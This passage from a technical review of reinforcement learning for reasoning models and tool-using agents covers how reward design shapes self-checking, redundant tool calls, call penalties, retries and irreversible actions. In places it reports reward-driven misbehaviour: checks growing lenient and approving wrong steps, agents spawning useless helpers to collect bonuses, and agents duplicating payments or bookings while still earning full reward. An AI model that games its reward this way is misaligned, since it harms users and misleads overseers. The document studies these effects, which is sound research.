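The same pass/fail reward can teach a model to check often or never, depending on how often the checks reject correct steps. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained a network with 4 million parameters to multiply whole numbers step by step. After each step, the network could check its work, and it retried any step the check rejected. The experimenters set the checks' error rates by replacing the network's verdicts with correct ones and then adding errors at a fixed rate. In both versions, the checks accepted 10% of wrong steps. GRPO training raised the share of steps checked to 59.8% when the checks also rejected 10% of right steps, but reduced it to zero when they rejected 40%.

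The checks that the network abandoned could still have raised its accuracy. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the task, that checking helps whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.5. But the proof assumes unlimited computation. If 80% of proposed steps are right, their formula gives about 1.35 attempts per accepted step with the better checks and 2 with the worse ones. They attribute the change in behaviour to these extra attempts, because training limits the length of each solution. A length limit thus discourages checking even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

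Exploration also affected how often checks appeared. With the same reward, GRPO made checks frequent when Yu and colleagues sampled training answers at a temperature of 1.25, but checks stayed rare at a temperature of 1.

Training also made the checks more lenient. In 20 of the 25 cases where the network became much less likely to reject correct steps, it also became more likely to accept wrong ones. A model that learns to avoid damaging false alarms in this way will approve nearly every step it checks. This could explain what Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues observed, though nobody has shown that it happens in large language models.

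Kang and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In the two larger models, training improved the first answer much more than the checking. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Reinforcement learning does not always make answers longer, either. In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and its answers shrank from about 1,500 tokens to 650. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the base model averaged 466 tokens on MATH500, and every version trained with reinforcement learning stayed between 433 and 557. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that cut its reasoning almost to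 nothing under ordinary GRPO. A coding agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) ran its tests 2.87 times per attempt early in GRPO training and 1.58 times later, although this was a single run and the cause is unknown. These results suggest that scoring single attempts is not enough on its own to produce heavy checking.

### Other explanations of long reasoning

One alternative explanation is a side effect of the GRPO formula. In its standard form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its length. Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.00058 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, and a quarter of that for one of 4,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

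The mean answer lengths in *Residual Advantage* (2026) fit this pattern. Right answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens during training, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000. But the run doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because its reward penalised length only for right answers, a teacher model also guided the training, and harder problems tend to produce answers that are both longer and wrong.

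The length bias can affect training for pass@k as well as pass@1. Chen and colleagues' pass@k advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by one factor per problem, so dividing by length would distort both objectives in the same direction. They avoided the bias in their experiments by using a variant that weights all tokens equally. Deng and colleagues also didn't divide by each answer's own length, so that division can't have caused their Llama model's answers to shrink.

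Models can also learn to check by imitation. Several of the models in these studies are distilled, meaning that they learned from another model's written reasoning. Kang and colleagues tested this effect by training two ordinary models, without any reward, on solutions cut off after one to six statements of the answer. Each training set had the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longest versions wrote on average 5,636 more tokens after their first answer than models trained on the shortest. They were also about 4 points more accurate, almost entirely because their first answers were better. Imitation can therefore spread the habit of checking without any incentive, although it doesn't explain where the original model got the habit.

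As a third explanation, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a quick guess from the question before it starts reasoning, and keeps reconsidering when its reasoning leads to a different answer. To find the guess, they made three models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the model's reasoned answer. On three of their test sets, responses were 21% to 43% longer for the half with the larger gap. In the more detailed breakdowns they show, models took about as long to reach a first answer whatever the gap, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the extra length.

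Dang and colleagues then deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the model stated an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy changed little. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Much of the later reasoning was therefore redundant, and rereading the question helped to trigger it. This is compatible with the incentive argument, since a reward that doesn't penalize extra tokens doesn't discourage such a habit.

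### The missing comparison

No known study compares how much the same model checks its answers when trained for pass@1 and when trained for pass@k, with everything else kept equal. The claim that single-attempt rewards cause over-checking is therefore an inference. When Chen and colleagues say that pass@1 training produces "conservative actions", they mean that the model sticks to reliable solutions, not that it rechecks them.

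The closest evidence is indirect, but it suggests that single-attempt rewards discourage over-checking. *DeepCompress* (2025) compares answers of different lengths from the same models and finds that shorter answers did better with one attempt, while longer ones usually matched or beat them with several. If that pattern holds during training, rewarding single attempts should favour shorter answers.

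Changing how training computes advantages can affect how much a model reflects. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes a method that adjusts GRPO's advantages on the assumption that some marks are misleading. Models trained with this method gave answers 13% to 30% longer than those of the baselines, and they used reflection words more often as the assumed share of misleading marks grew. Pass@k training also rescales advantages, so it might change how much a model checks its answers even though its objective doesn't include checking.

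A fair comparison would also have to account for accuracy. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training runs with longer answers also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.87 across ten runs of one model and 0.97 across six of another. It does not establish whether length raised accuracy, better training led to longer answers, or something else caused both. If a model trained for eight attempts checked less than one trained for a single attempt, it might have learned less overall rather than learned to skip unnecessary checks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the two models at equal accuracy, with the same length limit, and count how many errors their checks repaired.

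## Redundant tool calls in agents trained only on the outcome

An agent is a language model that can act between stretches of reasoning, for instance by searching the web, opening a page or running code. It reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next one. The verifier marks the whole episode as one attempt, at the end, so the usual reward does not penalize a needless call. The user still pays for the call, because its result stays in the model's input and the model processes it again at every later step.

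### What counts as redundant

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, looked for needless calls in 221 attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps of searching, reading and computing. The attempts came from two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed every call and labelled it removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with its neighbour. It found removable calls in 183 attempts (82.8%), with an average of 5.7 in each of these. It classed 68.0% of all calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

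The redundancy took three forms, and one attempt could show several of them.

| Form | Typical behaviour | Share of the 183 attempts | Wrong answers among those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Searching off topic, confirming a settled fact again, splitting one lookup into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | Same tool, nearly the same request, same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Missed evidence | Ignoring a useful lead and searching elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

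The error rates don't prove that repetition causes failure, since an agent stuck on a hard question is likely both to repeat itself and to fail. Repetition also occurs in successful attempts. When asked about one trial, the larger model found it with its first search and fetched the page with its second call. Seven of its next nine calls searched for the same trial identifier again. It then ran Python three times to find the right field name, and answered correctly after 15 calls.

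Hindsight probably inflates the 68%. Suppose a record is in one of three archives, each equally likely. An agent that searches them in turn needs two searches on average, one of which finds nothing. A judge who reads the whole attempt could call half the searches removable, although no agent could have done better. A firmer test would remove the calls and check whether the outcome changes, but researchers seldom run it. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) collected 94 comparisons and diagnostic results on parts of agents. Twelve concerned ways of deciding whether a call is necessary, and none of these measured the effect on completed tasks.

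Ye and colleagues point to the training objective as the cause because the two models had similar rates of redundancy. They did not compare models trained on different objectives, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Charging for each call

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding only the final answer. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model increased from 2.2 to 6.8 Python calls per problem.

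An increase in tool calls doesn't necessarily mean that the added calls are redundant. *MTA-Agent* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average length of a search from 2.27 turns to 4.28, which the developers welcomed as more persistent research. Zeng and colleagues changed the reward to discourage tool calls. A right answer still earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but each call took 0.05 off the score of a right answer. They applied this reward to models already trained on outcomes alone, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 6.83 calls to 2.77. The next table gives accuracy in percent on three test sets, with the average number of calls in brackets.

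| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| 7B, charge per call | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
| 32B, charge per call | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by 0.6 in the larger one. The biggest loss, on the 2024 AIME, was little more than one problem in 30. Most of the calls that disappeared were therefore redundant, in the sense that the outcome hardly changed without them. The comparison is imperfect because the run that penalized tool calls also used larger groups of attempts, but it is the best evidence that an outcome-only reward leaves redundant calls in place.

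Zeng and colleagues explain the result by noting that a tool call raises the expected reward if it increases the probability of a right answer by more than the penalty for the call, expressed as a fraction of the reward for being right. With no penalty, any increase is enough, as with checks. With their penalty, a first call is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more than about 2.6% of its current value. The call must add at least 2.1 percentage points on a problem with a success rate of 0.8, but half a point is enough at 0.2. The threshold is lower on hard problems because the penalty applies only to right answers.

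The condition doesn't explain calls that bring no gain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Tool Use* that a model can learn to make these calls by association. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which don't. In one run, every factual question carried a meaningless label resembling the index entry of a web page. When they later put the label on school mathematics problems, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. An outcome reward can hardly correct a habit that rarely affects the answer. When another model judged each call and the agent lost 0.5 points for every unnecessary one, the searches nearly vanished without reducing accuracy.

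### How a price can backfire

*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training discourages a model from trying tools before it has learned to use them well. In an invented example, a beginner answers 28% of questions correctly from memory and 30% with a search, because its queries are poor. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search loses 0.05, searching earns 0.25 on average and memory earns 0.28, so training makes searches rarer. With practice, the model might have answered 70% correctly by searching, which would far outweigh the penalty, but it stops searching before it gets that practice. The models that learned to copy slow programs got stuck in the same way, because they had sampled too few good rewrites.

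Their method, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on how well the model already does. At least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question must do without tools, which shows whether the model needs them. A right answer then earns

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})},$$

where $d$ is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, $c$ is the number of calls, and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number among the right answers. An attempt without tools pays no penalty. If only 2 attempts succeed, two extra calls reduce the reward from 1 to 0.89. If 14 succeed, the same two calls reduce it to 0.24.

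A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged about 58 across nine benchmarks, compared with 54 under GRPO, and made 18% fewer calls. All of the reduction came from questions that required searching, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08, while calls on mathematics stayed at about one per problem. Without the adjusted reward, calls on the search benchmark HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the answer score dropped from 54.1 to 51.2. Chen, Tang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong, but they did not directly compare an early penalty with a late one.

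A related failure comes from the way GRPO computes advantages. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right, seven with one call and one with two, and each call subtracts 0.05 from the score. The scores are then 0.95 and 0.90. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is small here, so the attempt with two calls gets an advantage of −2.65. A wrong answer among seven right ones would get the same advantage in training without the penalty. A penalty of 0.0005 per call would also produce −2.65, so the size of the penalty has no effect on problems the model always solves.

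Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, call this sign reversal, because a right answer ends up with a negative advantage. A negative advantage is reasonable here, since the aim is to make the longer of two successful attempts less likely, but this one is so large that it makes one extra call as bad as an error. Fang and Sun compute separate advantages for correctness and for making fewer calls, and cap the second to keep it small relative to the first. On school-level problems, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.02 calls, compared with 0.83 under GRPO, and its accuracy was 92.8% instead of 91.0%. On the 2024 AIME it made 1.45 calls instead of 2.02 and scored 37.1% instead of 33.8%, but on another competition set it scored 2.4 points lower than GRPO.

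Prompting an agent to make fewer tool calls works less well than training it to. Ye and colleagues found that stating a call budget in the prompt lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on GAIA from 40.2% to 35.4% without reducing its calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on easy tasks, but also on hard tasks that needed them.

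Rewarding effort causes the opposite problem. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), models rewarded for each successful tool call make many redundant calls, and a bonus for working in parallel can lead an agent to start helpers that do nothing useful.

### A budget for each task

EAPO compares each attempt with the most economical correct attempt in its group. OTC-PO, an earlier method, does much the same. Ye and colleagues object that this standard tightens as the model's attempts get shorter. Their own method, CARE-PO, instead uses a reference budget that stays fixed during training. To set it, a judge model reduces a successful attempt from an existing dataset to its essential steps and lists the evidence those steps had to find. After a second check, the number of steps becomes the budget. The 300 training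 tasks had budgets of 3 to 5 calls, while the original attempts had used 7 to 12.

The cost of an attempt, in budgets, is

$$u = \frac{\text{calls}}{\text{budget}} + (1 - \text{share of the evidence found}),$$

where a call that exactly repeats an earlier one counts twice. The reward is

$$V\,\big[1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma\,(1-u)\big)\big],$$

where $V$ is 1 for a right answer. For a wrong answer, $V$ is at most 0.30, in proportion to the evidence found. With a budget of 4, $\gamma = 1$ and all the evidence found, a right answer earns 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four and 0.62 after eight. A right answer without any calls has found no evidence, so it earns 1.00 and gets no bonus for economy. No wrong answer can earn more than 0.45 and no right answer less than 0.50, so saving calls can't make up for a mistake.

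The setting $\gamma$ controls the penalty for each tool call. During training, a tag in the prompt specified low effort ($\gamma = 1.5$) or high effort ($\gamma = 0.67$), so a user can later choose between fewer calls and more thorough work without retraining the model.

Ye and colleagues also add the original successful attempt to each group, to protect against a collapse to no calls at all. Without it, if all eight attempts at a task make no calls and fail, they all score zero, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. The original attempt raises the group's average, so the eight failures get negative advantages. The method sets any negative advantage for the original to zero, so the original has no direct effect on the update when the model's own attempts are better.

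The table gives success rates on GAIA in percent, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5 (8.3) | 28.1 (4.1) | 31.9 (5.0) | 31.9 (7.6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2 (8.3) | 40.6 (5.0) | 39.8 (3.4) | 43.8 (4.4) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3 (10.7) | 52.1 (5.6) | 57.4 (5.2) | 54.7 (6.1) |

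The figures for OTC-PO at 27 billion parameters come from early in its training. After step 300, that model almost stopped calling tools and averaged 0.01 calls per attempt. CARE-PO models kept using tools at every size.

At low effort, the 9-billion-parameter model made 59% fewer calls than before training and was about as successful. This is better evidence of redundancy than the judge's labels, because the agent worked without the missing calls. More than half of the reduction came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had ended in a wrong answer. But the judge classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary, and the model did worse on questions that needed fewer lookups. On 2Wiki, where most answers take two lookups, its success rate dropped from 75.8% to 63.2%.

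Ye and colleagues compare their models with untrained ones and with models trained under other efficiency rewards, but not with a model rewarded only for the outcome on the same tasks. Some of the gain in success may therefore come from the additional training rather than from their efficiency reward.

### Why a larger k is not a price

Training for several attempts changes which tasks a model learns from, but no choice of $k$, the number of attempts, trains it to drop a tool call that leaves its success rate unchanged. The same is true of useless checks. A penalty on effort, by contrast, changes when the model stops.

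When tool calls lower accuracy, pass@k training may discourage them less than pass@1 training does. Zeng and colleagues found that access to tools often lowered accuracy on problems that models could already solve without them. Pass@1 training penalises such calls because they make the model fail more often. Pass@8 training puts almost no weight on tasks that the model usually solves, so on those tasks it gives almost no signal to stop. None of these studies measured redundant calls under both objectives, so this difference remains a prediction.

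Once effort has a price, $k$ does affect when to stop, as in the comparison between checking an answer and starting again. Suppose every call costs $c$ in each of the $k$ attempts, and one more call per attempt would raise the success rate $p$ by a small amount $\Delta$. By the weight formula, pass@k then rises by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}\Delta$ and the cost by $kc$, so the call pays only if

$$\Delta > \frac{c}{(1-p)^{k-1}}.$$

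With a penalty of $c = 0.01$ per call and a single attempt, an extra call must raise the chance of success by at least one percentage point to be worth making. With eight attempts, it must raise an attempt's chance of success by about two points on a task where each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, and no gain is large enough when $p = 0.5$, because the other seven attempts already provide most of the reliability that the call could add. A trainer who wants agents to stop early on easy tasks could therefore combine a larger number of attempts $k$ with a penalty on calls, but a larger $k$ would not be enough without the penalty.

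### Parallel agents that repeat one another

Agents that run in parallel can also be redundant, because they may repeat one another's work. Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, ran four copies of a search agent on each question and compared their first queries. With Qwen3-8B, two copies' first queries typically shared about 80% of their words. The copies then retrieved much the same documents, and each based its later searches on what it had found. On one question, all four sent the same query, took the same wrong award number from an unrelated paper and used up their turns without finding the right record.

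The questions that all four copies failed tended to be those where their first queries were most similar. That might only be because hard questions leave fewer ways to begin, so Murali and colleagues varied the first queries directly. They had the model write 16 possible first queries in one go, picked the four that differed most, and gave one to each copy. For Qwen3-8B, the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly rose from 38.6% to 46.0%, averaged over five sets of questions that require several lookups. Raising the sampling temperature helped less, and choosing varied queries at later turns as well brought no further gain on the three web benchmarks where they tried it. As with the five adapters trained to complement one another, the benefit came from choosing the attempts together.

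Training on pass@k doesn't directly reward such a division of labour, because it treats all wrong answers to a problem alike. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add this incentive in *DPEPO*. Their agent works in four copies of a simulated household or laboratory at once, and an attempt succeeds if the agent reaches the goal in any of them. They considered the reward for success too coarse to guide single steps, so they added a second reward that shrinks whenever the agent repeats an action, within one copy or across copies.

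Agents can also avoid duplication by talking to each other, though this takes effort too. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 100 agents for each task. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and better than one team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested one. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine agents on a shared reward under a time limit, with a message board for coordination. Eight independent agents and a selector, using the same number of tokens, had average scores similar to the organised group's across 12 benchmarks, but the developers estimate that the group needed only a little over half the time.

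## Retries inside one episode and actions that cannot be repeated

The number of attempts, $k$, counts whole episodes, so a coding agent that rewrites its program after a failed test is still on its first attempt. Training on such episodes maximises pass@1, but it can still reward an episode in which early steps fail and a later one succeeds, much as pass@k rewards a set of attempts in which at least one succeeds.

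Suppose an agent has to write one function, each try works with probability 0.5, and the agent can run tests to see whether it worked (the numbers here are invented). With up to three tries, the agent succeeds with probability $1-0.5^3 = 0.875$. If a careless first try works only 30% of the time, the total falls to 0.825. That is a drop of 5 percentage points, compared with 20 if the agent had only one try. The drop is a quarter as large because the first try matters only when both later tries fail, which has probability 0.25. This is the same factor, $(1-p)^{k-1}$, that weights problems under pass@k.

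The example also suggests that this kind of training should improve recovery from errors more than the first try. Raising the first try's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the total to 0.90, while raising the chance of both later tries to 0.6 lifts it to 0.92. With $T$ equally good tries, a small improvement in recovery raises the total $T-1$ times as much as an equal improvement in the first try, or about nine times as much for an agent with ten turns.

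However, tries within an episode aren't independent. An error message can make the second try better than the first, but an agent can also repeat its mistake. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a trained agent in a simulated household that repeated an invalid action, and got the same failure message, until it ran out of steps. They reduced such loops by subtracting from the reward whenever an observation matched an earlier one in the episode.

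### Scoring several linked episodes

Training can also score several episodes together. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave an agent up to three episodes at the same task, each from the same starting point. Before each new episode, the agent wrote a note on what had gone wrong. Success counted in full in the first episode, 0.6 as much in the second, and 0.36 as much in the third. The comparison model, also Qwen3-4B, trained on the same number of episodes, each scored separately. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three episodes.

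| Task | Episodes scored separately | Three linked episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

Linking the episodes lowered first-episode success on MineSweeper and Webshop but not on Sokoban. A likely reason is that Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so a failed first episode reveals little that the agent couldn't have worked out. In MineSweeper, a lost game shows where some of the mines are. The agent therefore seems to have given up early success where failure was informative, rather than becoming careless in general.

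Another training method, *MAGE* (2026), rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. Before any discounting, these improvements add up to the last episode's score, so a poor start does not lower the total reward if the agent finishes well.

### Turns and attempts as two separate budgets

Measuring an agent's ability requires specifying how many episodes it gets and how many turns each episode allows. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of $k$ independent episodes succeeds when each may last at most $T$ turns. More episodes can't always replace more turns. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director's name and then search for that person's nationality. If each episode allows only one search, the agent can't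 do the second, however many episodes it gets.

Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that need two searches. On 100 new questions where the second search depends on the first, the untrained model answered 77 correctly at least once in 64 episodes per question, and the trained model answered 81. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model missed and missed one that it solved, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in five. With a single episode per question, the two models performed about equally well.

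Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on programming with test feedback, tool use, database queries, a grid maze and command-line tasks. The trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of episodes grew, up to the 128 tested. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for single-turn mathematics and programming. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't train the same models on single-turn problems, so the contrast is between separate studies.

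Their explanation is that long episodes multiply small differences. On the command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but it assigned the trained model's successful episodes a far lower probability than the trained model did. Suppose a task takes 50 suitable steps in a row. A model that picks a suitable step 80% of the time completes the sequence about once in 70,000 episodes, so 128 episodes will almost never include a success. At 95% per step, it succeeds in one episode out of 13. Concentrating probability on steps the model could already take can therefore let it complete whole tasks that it would otherwise almost never complete.

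### Better recovery, no better steps

The trained models' advantage depended on having enough turns. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight episodes, with a quarter, half and all of the turn budget. The last column is for a training method described below.

| Task and full budget | Before training | Trained at full budget | Trained with varied budgets |
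|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maze, 70 turns | 30.3 / 49.1 / 61.6 | 28.7 / 55.1 / 72.4 | 37.6 / 61.1 / 73.5 |
| Programming, 10 turns | 34.0 / 43.5 / 48.3 | 29.2 / 48.0 / 59.0 | 38.1 / 54.3 / 61.2 |
| Tool use, 24 turns | 3.0 / 15.6 / 26.4 | 2.5 / 17.6 / 30.2 | 8.5 / 23.0 / 30.8 |
| Database queries, 10 turns | 23.1 / 28.8 / 33.5 | 23.1 / 32.2 / 46.0 | 28.9 / 37.7 / 47.5 |

Ordinary training added between 4 and 13 points when the model had all its turns, but added nothing or lowered the score when it had a quarter of them. The largest reversal was in programming with the 8-billion-parameter model, where training raised the score from 56.8% to 66.5% with all the turns but lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5% with a quarter of them. Some mazes and tool tasks are impossible in so few turns, but that can't explain the drop in programming, where one correct submission is enough.

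Zhu and colleagues tested whether training had improved individual steps by putting the trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter models in the same intermediate situations, half drawn from each model's episodes. In each situation, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared the average quality. They measured quality in programming as the share of tests the submitted program passed, and in the maze as the exact value of the move, assuming perfect play afterwards. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the maze situations.

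After an error, the order reversed and the trained model did better. The experimenters inserted a bad move into the maze episodes and had a small model damage the programs so that they passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose the better action in 67.3% of the programming situations and 65.7% of the maze situations. It also finished the task more often than the untrained model, in 38.5% of programming cases compared with 22.9%, and in 51.3% of maze cases compared with 38.6%. These artificial errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves, but the trained model also did better on 191 real tool-call errors, correcting 41.4% of them in its next action compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

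The value of recovery predicts this pattern. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tries, and training changes it so that its first try works 40% of the time and each later try works 70% of the time. The trained agent then succeeds less often than the original when it has one turn (40% versus 50%), but more often when it has three (about 95% versus 87.5%).

Step quality was lower in the comparison at the end of training, and it also fell during training. In programming, average reward per episode rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps, measured on a fixed set of situations, fell by 0.097.

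Part of this decline may arise because the reward doesn't penalize detours, and part may come from the measure itself. The measure lowers the value of a maze move by 5% for every further step to the goal, so a two-move detour lowers it by about 10%. The reward used in training had no such discount, so reaching the goal on move 60 counted as much as reaching it on move 10. In programming, a submission that fails many tests may still reveal something useful for the next one. The results also fit a different explanation, that giving the whole episode a single advantage is too crude a way to teach individual steps. With GiGPO, an algorithm that compares actions taken from the same state and discounts later rewards, the trained model made better maze moves than the untrained one. In programming, where exact states seldom recur, GiGPO brought no consistent improvement. Because GiGPO changes both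 the credit for steps and the value of speed, the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Training with fewer chances to recover

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the reward unchanged and varies the number of turns. For each training task, it randomly sets the turn budget to 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the full budget, and tells the model how many turns remain. An episode that runs out of turns earns zero. An early mistake is harder to recover from with few turns, so training favors good early steps more strongly.

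Averaged over the four tasks in the table, both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat full-budget training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. With the full number of turns, it did about as well or slightly better. Step quality stayed level or rose a little during training.

Some of the gain may come simply from practice with short budgets. A model that has always started with ten turns may plan badly when the prompt gives it three, even if it could write a good program right away. The improvement in step quality suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. All the success figures count eight episodes per task, so they are weak evidence of how well the agent would do for a user who runs it once with few turns.

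### When the second try is not available

A policy can lose its advantage when it moves from training to use, whether that advantage came from running several episodes or from retrying within one. Training for pass@8 assumes that someone can run eight episodes and pick one that passed, and training with test feedback assumes that the tests will be available in use. If three programs each have an independent 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works, but if there is no way to tell which ones work, submitting one at random succeeds only half the time.

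Repeated attempts can also do harm when they act on the world. If eight copies of an agent each write a proof, the user can discard seven, but if each copy books a flight, the user is left with eight bookings. An operator can avoid this by running the attempts in separate copies of the system they act on and carrying out only the chosen plan, but those copies must behave like the original.

An agent can't retry after an action that can't be undone, even if the episode has turns left. In the earlier example, the agent that had learned to recover succeeded 95% of the time with three turns. If a first error would delete the only copy of a database, that agent succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 50% for the untrained agent. Zhu and colleagues warn about this risk for financial and database operations, although they didn't measure the harm from such errors.

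*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others, such as renaming a file, can be undone exactly. A third group can only be compensated for, as when a customer pays a fee to cancel a booking, and a fourth can't be remedied at all. Once an agent has taken an action from the last two groups, a better model or planner can't make it easier to reverse. Only different tools can, such as an interface with a cancellation function. Before the agent acts, however, a better policy can still help by delaying irreversible steps until the end of the task, when the instructions are less likely to change.

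Agent training gives a model little reason to learn that habit if every episode starts from a fresh copy of the environment and the reward covers only the final result. In robotics, where resets are laborious, researchers have tried training without them. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies how many states are irreversible in eight simulated manipulation tasks, and finds that training without resets fails as their number grows, because the robot gets permanently stuck. The experiments don't involve language models, but they show how much ordinary training relies on resets.

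A trainer can add the missing penalty for irreversible errors to the reward, and the arithmetic is the same as for the penalty on wrong answers. An agent that loses 9 points for an irreversible error and earns 1 for success should act only when it is at least 90% sure, and otherwise gather more information or ask. The penalty has to apply to every irreversible error in the episode. If it depends only on the final state, an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account and then to the right one may still get the full reward.

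### Checking the state before trying again

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether its action failed. A payment request can go through while the confirmation gets lost, and an agent that treats the missing reply as a failure then pays twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy. After an unclear result, a program around the tool checks whether the intended change has already happened, and tries again only if it hasn't. The program also labels each request, so that a server that supports such labels can recognise and ignore a repeat.

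The experiment used two simulated office tasks with timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. Every agent used the same small Gemini model, and each condition had 25 runs.

| Task, at the highest fault level | Duplicate actions, blind retry | Duplicate actions, check first | Success, blind retry | Success, check first |
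|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

In the invoice task, the agent that retried blindly reached the right final state in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76% of them. Training that rewarded only the final state would have given this behaviour nearly the maximum reward.

In a further comparison on the customer task, checking mattered more than retrying. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%. An agent that checked first and then retried if necessary did about as well, with 72% success and duplicates in 28% of runs. An agent that retried without checking succeeded in 58% of runs and created duplicates in 42%. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction, because the prompt told that agent to retry without checking and to leave out the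 labels. Without those instructions, it might have checked on its own.

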